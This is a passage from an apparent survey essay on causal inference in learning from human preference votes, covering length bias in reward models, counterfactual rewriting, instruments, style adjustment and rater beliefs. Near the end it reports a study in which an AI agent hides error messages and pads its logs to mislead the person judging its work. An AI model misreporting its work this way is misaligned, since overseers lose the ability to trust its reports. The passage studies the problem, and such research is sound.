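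Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also show that methods that try to learn the underlying causal features can make reward models more robust. With full alignment, however, none of the models did much better than guessing, as one would expect when latent positivity fails. The original data do not record how the same person would have chosen with a different objective, so the experiment used synthetic labels for those choices. It therefore shows how reward models behave under this kind of confounding, but not how common the confounding is.

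The conditions for it are common. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers more than 100,000 comparisons in which people talked to two anonymous models about whatever mattered to them. Demographics explained only about 1% of how they judged, so recording age and sex would probably do little to capture what each person wanted, and a developer would have to ask them.

Another solution is to also assign prompts at random, but raters then judge answers to questions they never asked. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter knows what the job is and whether the draft sounds like them, while a paid rater has to guess. A developer could do both, by letting users write and judge as usual and then giving a sample of their prompts to other raters whose objectives are recorded. If the second group judges coding answers differently from the first, the developer should not train the reward model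 to treat the first group's taste as a result of the subject being coding.

### Rewriting the answers

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation the gold standard and suggest collecting pairs of answers that differ in a single factor. Such pairs rarely occur naturally, but a language model can produce them by rewriting an existing answer. Researchers call this counterfactual rewriting, because the new text represents the answer that would have existed if one factor had been different. Adding the rewrites to a reward model's training data is called counterfactual augmentation.

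Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, applied the idea to length. They took 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer was preferred and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. Some rewrites kept the meaning and changed the length, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition. Others kept the length and changed the content, for example by dropping details or replacing facts. This gave about 945,000 new pairs, and an automatic check of the meaning rejected around 1% of them.

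They first used the rewrites to diagnose length bias. A reference reward model scored each original pair, then scored it again with one answer made longer or shorter. A pair counted as biased if its ranking reversed in more than half of these comparisons, and 47% of pairs met that threshold. The figure would probably be lower for feedback in general, because the longer answer had won in every pair in the sample.

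For the biased pairs, Kim and colleagues cut the winner to the length of the loser and trained a new reward model to prefer the original loser to the shortened winner. They also trained it to prefer each answer to a version of the same length with worse content. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3% on votes from the Arena comparison site in which people preferred a much shorter answer. A language model trained with the new reward model wrote answers 45% shorter than before, and its win rate on an automatic test that adjusts for length rose from 19.0% to 37.2%.

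These gains look less impressive next to the other results. An accuracy of 49.3% is about chance, and so is the average on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, which went from 48.6% to 50.6%. The new reward model had largely stopped favouring long answers, but it showed little ability to recognise good ones on these tests. Without the length adjustment, the language model's win rate rose only from 28.5% to 32.6%.

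In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) vary the quality of answers without trying to list the superficial features that might mislead a reward model. A language model names the attributes that should matter for a question, such as factuality or relevance, and rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of them. The better version is automatically labelled as preferred. Srivastava and colleagues also take pairs of answers, match them with an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. An explanation of photosynthesis is useless to someone asking about mortgages, however long or neatly formatted it is, so these ties discourage the reward model from giving credit for length or layout. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, RewardBench accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training.

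Developers can also create ties without rewriting any answers. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) swaps answers between prompts. An answer written for the prompt is labelled as better than one written for a different prompt, and two answers from other prompts are labelled as a tie. This raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on the reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Srivastava and colleagues used a version of this method to train a model on their own data, and it scored 82.5%.

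The new labels in these three studies come from a rule rather than from human raters, so the augmented data are not new evidence about what people want. The rule reflects a decision that certain features should not count, which may be sensible but can conflict with people's tastes. For example, someone given two off-topic answers might well prefer the shorter one. Better test scores also do not show that the method removed the bias, because optimisation may exploit a different feature instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found that none of 30 published mitigation studies reported enough evidence to rule this out.

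### What else a rewrite changes

The main objection to rewriting responses is that, like an instruction to be brief, it may change more than the intended feature. Kim and colleagues note that asking for an answer in five words may alter its content as well as its length, so they instruct the rewriter to preserve the meaning and then check the result. Srivastava and colleagues concede that a paraphrase can accidentally change the substance, and that improving the substance can change the style. They prove that training on rewrites can approximately recover the true reward, but the proof assumes ideal rewrites. If the rewrites are not ideal, a separate exclusion restriction is needed, namely that rewriting affects choices only through the intended feature.

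Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer a partial reply. They want to measure how a reward model responds to a feature, and they observe that GPT-4o tends to correct typos whatever it is asked to change. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore mixes the effect of the feature with the effect of better spelling. To avoid this, they rewrite the text a second time, changing the feature back, and compare the two rewrites, which both have good spelling.

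Reber and colleagues give the example of a misspelt film review that begins with a vowel. The reward model scores it −7.6 and scores a rewrite that begins with a consonant −5.6, which suggests that the vowel lowered the score by two points. But when that rewrite is itself rewritten to begin with a vowel again, the score is still −5.6, so the whole difference came from the typos. When the researchers added typos to a growing share of the words in reviews beginning with a vowel, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it.

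The method gives the right average effect under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must affect the reward additively, without changing the effect of the feature itself. The first assumption is plausible for typos but much less so for length, because a rewriter tends to add detail when lengthening an answer and remove it when shortening one.

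In an invented example of this, a short, misspelt answer has a score of zero. Extra length lowers the score by 0.2, the detail that comes with it raises the score by 0.3, and correcting the spelling raises it by 0.5.

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| Short original | 0 |
| Long rewrite | −0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Short rewrite of the long rewrite | 0.5 |

The single rewrite puts the effect of length at +0.6. The double rewrite puts it at 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1, which is much closer to −0.2 but still has the wrong sign. Rewriting twice removes the effect of the spelling but not the effect of the detail, because the detail changes with the length.

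Reber and colleagues did test length, using a classifier that judges whether a film review is positive. Length should not affect the classifier's judgement, and the estimated effect from the double rewrites was near zero even when the longer reviews in the data were mostly positive. This is good evidence that the method removes correlations already present in the data. It is weaker evidence about lost detail, because a review can lose half its detail and remain just as positive, while a rater looking for a useful answer would notice the loss.

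For real reward models, the double rewrites gave much smaller effects of length than simply comparing long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that the much-discussed length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Both rounds of rewriting together cost only about $60 for 25,000 reviews.

### Showing the rewrites to people

Reber and colleagues measured reward models, which can score any number of texts. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed double rewrites to human raters as well. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each feature and three judgements per pair. Each pair consisted of an answer with more of the feature and its rewritten counterpart.

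Averaged across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for humans and +0.36 for a reward model. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, which fell to 32.5% after Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models on extra pairs in which the answer with more of the feature lost. With 100 pairs per feature, a share near one half has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the results for single features are rough.

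Formatting was the exception. Models chose the answer with a list about 90% of the time, and reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs, so most people must have chosen the list too. Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that in ordinary training data, when only one of two answers had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. Those choices alone don't show whether people liked the lists or something else about the answers, but the rewrites make it more likely that they liked the lists. A developer who trained a reward model to treat formatting as irrelevant would be overriding that preference.

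Of these studies, this one comes closest to the experiment that the case for randomisation requires, because people made the choices and the researchers controlled how the answers differed. It still relies on GPT-4o to keep everything else the same when it rewrites an answer. A list that it makes from a paragraph may also be shorter or easier to follow, and we cannot tell from the votes which of these differences people preferred.

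### When a rewrite is an instrument

Suppose a coin toss decides whether raters compare the original answer or a longer rewrite of it with the same rival answer. If the rewriter hits its target length exactly and changes nothing else, this is an ideal experiment, and the change in the log-odds of beating the rival is the effect of the added length. If the rewrite adds π units of length and also κ units of quality, the coin toss is an instrument for length with a bias of κ/π, just like an instruction to be brief.

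Rewriting is a strong instrument because it can change an answer's length a great deal, whereas a generation setting may hardly affect it. The two versions also share most of their content, so most of the answer's quality cancels out of the comparison. In the invented example of answer length, where quality has a variance of 1, an instrumental estimate from 400 different pairs would have a standard error of 0.05 even with unlimited raters for each pair. Comparing two versions of the same answers removes that source of error if the rewrite doesn't change quality. Neither advantage reduces κ, and if content grows in proportion to the words added, a bigger rewrite has the same bias as a small one.

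The rewriter may also miss its target, so the analysis should use the coin toss and not just the resulting lengths. Suppose the instruction is to halve answers of 200 words. Padded answers might shrink to 100 words, while dense ones stop at 160 because there is nothing left to cut. Comparing votes for the 100-word and 160-word versions would then mean comparing padded answers with dense ones, which would bring back the original confounding. Comparing all the rewritten answers with all the originals avoids this. If half the answers are padded, the average cut is 70 words, and dividing the difference in votes by 70 gives an average effect per word in which each padded answer counts two and a half times as much as a dense one.

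Human checkers can help with κ by looking for information that appears in only one version of an answer. Discarding pairs that differ in this way makes the exclusion restriction more believable. But the estimate then covers only answers that a rewriter can shorten or lengthen without changing the information in them, and those that can be shortened this way were probably too long to begin with.

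## The case for adjusting for known features

A developer has the full text that raters read, whereas an economist studying demand for coats may have no record of how well each coat hangs. If raters reward a clear explanation or a correct date, it is in the text, so the developer can in principle measure any quality that raters see. On this view, the developer does not need instrumental variables or new experiments. The existing votes are enough if the developer measures every feature that both correlates with length and influences raters, then compares answers that are alike in those features.

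The developer needs to adjust for a summary of the text that captures its quality but still lets length vary. Holding the whole text fixed would also fix its length, leaving no difference in length to compare.

### Adding style to the regression

The Arena comparison site ranks language models with a Bradley–Terry regression. Each vote is one row of data, with +1 in the column of the model on the left, −1 in the column of the model on the right and 0 everywhere else. A logistic regression on these columns gives every model a strength. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the site's developers added four columns, for length and for the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each column contains

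(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes a gap of 20 tokens count for more between short answers. Before rescaling, it is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, and 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

| Columns added | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
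| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four columns included, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Adding length to the regression lowers the coefficient on lists from 0.111 to 0.031, so most of the apparent effect of lists was due to length. The coefficient on length may in turn reflect a feature that the regression omits. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

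The model strengths already control for each model's average quality, so the length coefficient does not simply reflect good models writing more. But quality also varies among a single model's answers. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, differences between models' averages account for only 9% of the variance in judged accuracy.

Developers can keep adding features to the adjustment. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji and sentiment, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adjusts for loading time, which can sway raters even though it is not in the text.

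### Grading the answers

A language model can estimate whether an answer is true, which counting can't show. *The Value of Personalization* took 128,317 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 and had a language model, GLM 5.2, grade both answers in each pair from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy. The paper added the grade to the choice model alongside the style features and a term for each language model. It assumed only that a lower grade never makes an answer more attractive, and estimated from the votes how much each step on the scale matters.

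Accuracy mattered most, especially at the lower end of the scale. For a user with average tastes, an answer graded 7 beats an otherwise similar one graded 3 in 73% of decisive votes, but a perfect answer beats one graded 7 in only 57%. With accuracy, the other features and the language model held fixed, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time.

That 60% could mean that users like length, or that longer answers have merits the grade doesn't measure. The researchers told the grader to ignore helpfulness as well as style, so a useful example that makes an answer longer but no more accurate counts towards the effect of length.

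### What an imperfect measure leaves behind

Even a grade that covers every kind of quality will contain errors. In the invented example of answer length, the log-odds are −0.2p + ξ and length is p = z + ξ. Suppose the analyst has a noisy measure of ξ, with errors unrelated to anything else, and includes it in the regression. Let r be its reliability, the share of its variance that comes from ξ. The coefficient on length is then

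−0.2 + (1 − r)/(2 − r)

| Reliability of the measure | Estimated effect of length |
|---|---|
| 0 (no information) | +0.30 |
| 0.50 | +0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 |
| 1 (exact) | −0.20 |

A noisy measure of ξ misses part of it, and length still helps predict that part, so the regression attributes some of that part's effect to length. At a reliability of 0.75, 40% of the bias remains, and the analyst would conclude that raters don't care about length.

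Real grades may be about this reliable. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded a sample of the same answers, and its grades had a correlation of 0.76 with the original ones. If the two graders' errors were independent and equally large, this correlation would equal the reliability. But two language models may well miss the same mistakes, in which case the reliability is lower. The regression also depends on differences between two answers' grades, and error accounts for a larger share of the variation in these differences than in the grades themselves. The graders agreed on which answer was more accurate, or that the two were equal, in only 58% of pairs.

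Grades from a second grader can help correct the bias as well as reveal it. If the analyst uses them as an instrument for the first grader's grades, and the two graders' errors are unrelated to each other and to length and quality, the estimate in the example returns to −0.2. Errors that the graders share would still bias the estimate.

Graders can also be biased by length. Suppose the grade equals ξ + 0.1p, with no random error, so longer answers get an undeserved bonus. The regression now gives −0.3, because the length coefficient offsets the bonus. Adjustment can therefore overshoot, and the analyst may not know the direction of the remaining bias.

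### What the recorded features miss

All of these methods assume that no remaining factor affects both length and choice once the developer has adjusted for the recorded features. The developer cannot confirm this from the votes, but the votes can show that the recorded features do not fully account for what raters reward.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide such a test in *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence*. They predict the feedback from the recorded features alone, then check whether answers with similar content have similar prediction errors. They measure content with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. If the recorded features captured everything relevant in the text, similar answers would have unrelated errors.

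A clear pattern remained in 3,400 answers with human quality ratings after adjustment for prompt length, answer length and the number of ratings (p = 0.002). The result was similar for a language model's choices between 3,000 pairs of Arena answers, after adjustment for length and for which models wrote the answers (p = 0.0008). The evidence was weaker for human error labels on 1,000 mathematical solutions (p = 0.07).

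Content presumably matters beyond length, but content left out of the adjustment biases the length coefficient only if it is correlated with length. The test therefore can't show that an adjusted estimate is wrong, though it does put the burden on the developer to explain why the omitted content would be uncorrelated with length.

### Adjusting for the setting

Some confounders are facts about the setting in which people made their choices. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) adjust for two of these in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the confounder is whether the task was about helpfulness or harmlessness. In a collection of Reddit answers, it is which of 18 forums the question came from. The paper's method, Causal DPO, modifies direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward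 model.

Let u be the recorded setting. The adjustment formula is

P(choice | do(prompt, A, B)) = Σᵤ P(choice | prompt, A, B, u) P(u)

The developer estimates preferences separately for each setting of the known feature, then averages the estimates, weighting each by how common that setting is overall. In the earlier example, programmers chose the longer answer 30% of the time and students chose it 70% of the time, and the raw figure for coding prompts was 34%. If the two groups are equally common overall, the adjusted figure is 50% for both coding and history prompts.

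Le and colleagues state the assumption explicitly, as "No Unmeasured Confounding". Their algorithm inserts a label for the setting into each prompt, but it either draws the label independently of the setting in which the comparison took place or uses every label in turn. A student's vote would therefore also count as evidence of what programmers prefer. With enough data, the model would learn the same preferences under every label, and averaging them would give the unadjusted figure of 34%.

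The method predicted choices better than ordinary direct preference optimisation. With the largest of three language models, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 64.5% on the Reddit data and from 60.2% to 62.9% on HH-RLHF. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 comparisons. If so, the larger gain is about 15 more correct predictions. The gains are unlikely to come from removing confounding, given how the algorithm assigns labels.

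### Learning what to ignore

Listing features by hand will always miss some, so other researchers try to learn the division from data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CausalRM, which converts the list of numbers from which a reward model normally computes its score into two shorter lists, one meant to hold the causes of people's preferences and the other everything else.

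The model computes the reward from the causal list alone. A penalty on the information in that list encourages the model to leave out whatever isn't needed to compute the reward. A second predictor is trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal list, while training also adjusts the lists so that it predicts poorly. The two lists together must contain enough to reconstruct the original numbers, which stops the model from discarding information altogether.

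CausalRM predicted 72.3% of choices in Anthropic's dialogue data, compared with 70.6% for an ordinary reward model, and 62.3% compared with 59.7% on other dialogue data. The gap was wider when Yang and colleagues planted a cue in the training data, adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the winning answers and 20% of the losing ones. On test answers that had the phrase at random, the ordinary model's accuracy was 59.2%, 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data. CausalRM's was 70.6%, only 1.7 points lower.

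The researchers added the phrase after people had voted, so it can't have influenced the votes, and ignoring it was clearly right. Nobody knows in advance whether length should be ignored too. The training procedure can't determine this either, since it is given only which answers won. It pushes anything that predicts the winner out of the non-causal list, so if length predicts the winner because careful answers are long, length belongs in the causal list by that standard. The planted phrase was also a strong predictor, so the procedure's stated aims don't explain why CausalRM largely ignored it. The method may be useful in practice, but its designers call the list "causal" based on what they hope it contains.

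In the worked example, two worlds with opposite effects of length produced identical data on length and log-odds, so splitting a representation can't distinguish them. A reward model also takes the rest of the text as input and may recover ξ from it, but it then relies on the same assumption as the regression with style terms.

### When length is worth having

Many of these methods treat the influence of length as an error to remove. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, object that some questions need long answers. They compared an ordinary reward model with two methods that suppress the influence of length. One balances the training data, and the other, ODIN, splits the reward into a length part and a quality part and keeps only the quality part. Their own method also splits the reward but then adds the length part back with a weight that depends on the prompt.

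They divided the test pairs by how the winner's length compared with the loser's, calling one group length-sensitive and the other length-neutral.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, length-sensitive pairs | Errors, length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Prompt-dependent length | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

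Suppressing length reduced accuracy by three or four points, and Bu and colleagues conclude that the two methods removed a legitimate influence. But accuracy would also fall if raters disliked length. In the invented example, a model that used only the true effect of −0.2 would predict that raters choose the shorter answer, and it would be wrong most of the time. Lower accuracy on votes from the same source shows that length was a useful predictor, which both sides already accept.

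Some other evidence supports the objection. *The Value of Personalization* finds that, with accuracy held fixed, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time on an average prompt and 66% of the time on prompts one standard deviation higher on one of the study's summary scores. Unmeasured helpfulness could explain part of this difference between prompts, but a single length penalty for every prompt looks hard to justify.

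### Length that the prompt asks for

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, offer a way to reduce length bias while still taking length into account when the user wants it. They first show that ordinary reward models can depend very little on the prompt. When they replaced each test prompt with an unrelated one, the models still picked the same answer in more than 85% of cases, and their accuracy hardly changed.

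Their remedy compares two prompts for the same answer. Suppose the winning answer has 180 words. They add "in 100 words or less" to its prompt and train the model to score the answer higher under the original prompt, because the answer breaks the new limit. If the losing answer has 250 words, they add a limit of 300 words, which the answer meets, and train the model to score it higher with the limit than without. Because each comparison uses the same answer, its length and quality stay fixed, and the model cannot use one as a proxy for the other. The two sides differ only in the length the user asked for.

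The model must be trained on both kinds of comparison. In the first kind, the prompt containing a limit always loses, so a model trained only on those comparisons learns to give answers lower scores whenever there is a limit, even if they respect it. Accuracy on the main test fell to between 50% and 58% when only the first kind was used.

For that test, GPT-4o rewrote every pair twice, once with the winner shorter and once with the winner longer, so a model that judged only by length would score 50%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model, an ordinary reward model scored 55.6%, ODIN 60.9% and the response-conditioned model 72.4%.

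The test assumes that the original winner would still win at either length. Bu and colleagues dispute this, giving the example of someone who asks "Explain to me like I'm five" and would probably prefer the longer version. As in the other rewriting experiments, a rule, rather than raters, assigns the new labels. The method teaches a reward model to respect a length that the user has stated. Most prompts don't state one, so the developer still has to infer the length those users want from confounded votes.

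## The case that choices do not reveal values

Instruments, randomised responses and adjustment all aim to measure how a feature affects choice. A developer could know this effect exactly and still not know what raters value. The market model assumes that shoppers can see the quality that the economist can't, but raters are often less able to judge quality. Someone comparing two answers about tax law may not know which is correct, and won't find out by choosing one or waiting a few minutes.

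### The length example with hidden quality

In the invented example of answer length, each unit of length lowers an answer's value to raters by 0.2, each unit of quality raises it by 1, and length differences arise as p = z + ξ. Suppose now that raters see the length but not the quality. They know from experience that better answers tend to be longer. Because z and ξ are independent normal variables with the same variance, half of any extra length reflects quality on average:

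E[ξ | p] = 0.5p

Raters who act on this expectation choose the first answer with

log-odds = −0.2p + 0.5p = 0.3p

The regression slope is +0.3, as before. The instrument now agrees with it:

Cov(log-odds, z) / Cov(p, z) = +0.3

The instrument correctly identifies the effect of an extra unit of length on votes, provided that raters can't tell padding from substance. But each unit of padding leaves the person who receives the answer 0.2 worse off.

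Setting the length at random also gives +0.3, since raters don't know that the length is random. Adjusting for quality gives +0.3 as well, even if the developer measures quality perfectly. The log-odds are exactly 0.3p, so a regression on length and quality gives length a coefficient of 0.3 and quality a coefficient of zero. The developer might conclude that raters don't care about quality, when they do care but can't see it.

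Most raters perceive some of a pair's quality. Suppose they combine this imperfect impression with length in the best possible way. The regression slope stays at +0.3 however good the impression is, while the instrument gives the same estimate that an analyst would get by adjusting for an equally noisy measure of quality. The raters are making the same calculation as that analyst, and they attribute to length whatever part of the quality they missed.

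The effect of length on votes also depends on which answers raters are used to. If developers padded answers at random until z had a variance of 4, length would be a poorer guide to quality, and E[ξ | p] would fall to 0.2p. Once raters had learned this, extra length would no longer win votes, even though the raters' values had not changed.

### Do raters infer quality from style?

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to this by showing people a language model's answer to a factual question, with an explanation, and asking how likely the answer was to be correct. The shortest explanations had a median of 9 words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. The longest had medians of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

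People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, they would have been more confident in the correct one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the shortest, compared with 50% by guessing. The longer explanations also contained reasons, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, as many raters do.

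A confident tone has a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators were less likely to spot factual errors in assertive answers. Experts also found fewer factual errors in more complex answers, but the annotators' error estimates hardly varied with complexity. Raters draw the correct inference from length in the length example, but a developer can't assume that they do so for every feature.

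### What economists assume about information

In the 2022 draft, Berry and Haile note that an economist who wants to predict how shoppers respond to a price does not need to know whether their choices differ because of tastes or mistakes. The distinction does matter for questions about giving people information, or about cardinal utility, which measures how much better one option is than another.

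A developer who wants answers that people would prefer if they knew the facts is asking a question of the first kind. Training a language model to increase a numerical reward then also raises a question of the second kind.

Gualdani and Sinha (2019), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, study what an economist can infer about preferences from people's choices without knowing how well informed those people are. People in the model may know everything about the options, nothing beyond a shared prior belief, or anything in between. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the option with the highest expected utility. In general, the economist can then narrow preferences down only to a set of possibilities. In simulations, a wrong assumption about information could produce estimates far from the truth.

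Gualdani and Sinha applied this to the 2017 British general election. Several conclusions about voters' preferences were clear-cut only under the assumption either that voters had full information or that they had none about the less publicised issues and candidates' qualities. Gualdani and Sinha also estimated that if voters had been fully informed, fewer would have abstained and both the Conservatives and Labour would have lost vote share. So the choices still carry information about preferences, but less than the standard model implies.

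### Separating preferences from mistakes

People may choose badly for reasons other than ignorance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, allow for every kind of mistake. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which includes all the person's biases and turns those wants into actions, the only part an observer sees.

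A rater who always picks the longer answer may like length and choose well, may dislike length and reliably do the opposite of what they want, or may want nothing in particular and pick long answers out of habit. The votes are the same in all three cases. More generally, any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner (a rule for turning rewards into choices) would produce that behaviour from that reward.

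This makes it risky to act on the person's behalf. Suppose an AI system can't tell whether the person wants R or its opposite, −R. Any gain under one is an equal loss under the other, so the system's shortfall from the best policy under R, plus its shortfall from the best policy under −R, equals the distance between the best and worst policies under R. At least one of the shortfalls must be half that distance or more, so no policy can guarantee a smaller shortfall than that.

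Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Given a program for the true pair, putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward gives a person who wants −R and does the reverse of what they want. This pair is almost exactly as simple and predicts the same behaviour. In another simple pair, the planner ignores the reward, and in a third, the reward equals 1 for whatever the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with an informal argument but no proof, that the true pair is considerably more complex than these because it has to describe human biases in detail.

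Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we need assumptions about what people want and how they err, which they call normative assumptions, and that behaviour alone can't supply them. We rely on these assumptions even to rule out that raters systematically choose the answers they like least, which nobody believes. Alternatives are more troublesome when both kinds of rater seem ordinary. For example, raters who like length, at 0.3 per unit, and ignore quality cast exactly the same votes as raters who dislike length but take it as a sign of quality they can't see.

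Accurate predictions of votes don't show which kind of rater a developer has. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, jsteinhardt (2018) explains that calling a variable in a model "the utility function" does not make it one. A model of drink purchases that omits temperature may predict sales well and still get people's tastes wrong. jsteinhardt suggests also requiring the model to predict well when conditions change. For the raters, that would mean telling them how good each answer is. Those who like length would keep voting as before, and the others would start voting for quality and against length.

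### Reward, attention and defaults

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies a narrower set of mistakes. For each pair of answers,

log-odds = η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in value that a rater would find after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β, which is never negative, measures how much attention the rater gives to that difference. The default η covers everything else that sways the vote, such as a habit of choosing the first answer or the more fluent one. Both β and η can vary from pair to pair.

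Suppose the log-odds are 0.4. Then Δ could be 0.4, with β equal to 1 and no default. But Δ could also be 4, with β equal to 0.1 and no default, or −1, with β equal to 1 and a default of 1.4. Xing proves that for any values of the answers and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed votes exactly. Without defaults, the better answer can't lose the majority vote, but we still can't tell from the data how much better it is.

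Votes may therefore split evenly either because the answers are close in value or because an important difference is hidden. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Hidden differences also take more votes to detect. When attention to a difference is already low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to establish which answer is better.

Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. With one choice of numbers, A gets 52.5% of the votes against B and the same share against C, while B gets 62% against C because the difference between B and C is easier to notice. The better answer wins a majority in every comparison, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair gives A a score of about 0.27, B about 0.33 and C zero, so it ranks B first.

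This happens because the log-odds from A to B, B to C and back to A sum to 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5, whereas the Bradley–Terry model requires them to sum to zero. Xing looked for such cycles in 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 32 language models. They accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). Limited attention could be the cause, but as Xing acknowledges, so could combining votes from different people on different prompts.

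Finding no cycles would be only weak evidence that the choices reveal values, either. In the example of hidden quality, the log-odds are 0.3 times the difference in length, and differences in length add up to zero around any loop of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model would therefore fit these votes perfectly and still give length the wrong sign.

### Modelling what raters believe

If raters judge an answer by what they believe about it, a developer who knew their beliefs could take them into account when interpreting the votes. Lang and Forré (2025) develop a method based on this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe an AI system's behaviour by a list of features, and a person gives each feature a weight. The person's feedback is calculated by multiplying each weight by the strength the person believes the feature has, then adding the results.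 The true value is the same sum calculated with the true strengths. Lang and Forré assume that the developer knows both the believed and the true strengths, so only the weights have to be inferred.

Some weights may remain undetermined. The remaining ambiguity is

Λ(ker E ∩ V)

Here E converts weights into feedback, and ker E contains the changes in weights that leave all the feedback the same. V is the set of weights considered possible, and Λ converts weights into true values. If the result contains only zero, Lang and Forré call the belief model complete, and feedback determines the true value of everything the system might do. (This is a different condition from the completeness of instruments, although both rule out differences that the data can't detect.)

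In one of their examples, a rater overlooks a security vulnerability in a program. If the rater never notices a vulnerability in any program, the feedback is consistent with any weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive one. A single program where the rater does notice one can be enough to determine the weight. Suppose the rater gives a score of 2 to the program with the overlooked vulnerability, and −3 to another that seems identical except for a vulnerability they spotted. The weight on vulnerabilities must then be −5. The developer, who knows that the first program also has a vulnerability, can correct its score to −3.

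Applying this to the length example shows that knowing the raters' beliefs may not be sufficient. Let a be the weight on length and b the weight on quality. Raters believe that quality is 0.5p, and their log-odds are 0.3p, so

a + 0.5b = 0.3

The true weights, −0.2 and 1, satisfy this equation, but so do 0.3 and 0. The developer needs some pairs where raters' beliefs about quality don't depend only on length. If the developer has experts grade a sample of answers and tells raters the grades, the log-odds for those pairs become ap + bξ, and a regression on length and quality gives both weights. This sample doesn't have to be large compared with the rest of the data.

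In practice, no developer knows exactly what raters believe. Lang and Forré show that a more flexible belief model is sufficient if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but have not tested this. Developers could also ask raters what they believe. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) takes this approach with language models as the choosers, eliciting their beliefs separately from their choices to divide their losses between factual errors and misaligned preferences. The same design could work with human raters if they can report their beliefs accurately.

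### Giving raters more information

Correcting raters' beliefs may be simpler than modeling them. If raters saw the quality of every answer, the instrument would again give −0.2.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people became better at telling a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones when they saw explanations selected so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence, but people's own answers to the questions did not become more accurate.

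Help can also mislead raters. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using retrieved passages, a language model's explanations, or both. When they were wrong, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas people without help were rightly unsure. A rater with a bad fact-check may be harder to correct than one who knows they are guessing.

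Inferring values from raters' choices is also difficult when the AI system controls what raters see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes an agent that carries out tasks on a computer while a person judges it from the log. The agent can make the person overestimate its work by hiding error messages. It may also produce needlessly detailed logs to reassure a sceptical person, even if that person would rather not have them. Outside checks are therefore more useful than a fuller account from the agent itself.

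### When there may be no value to reveal

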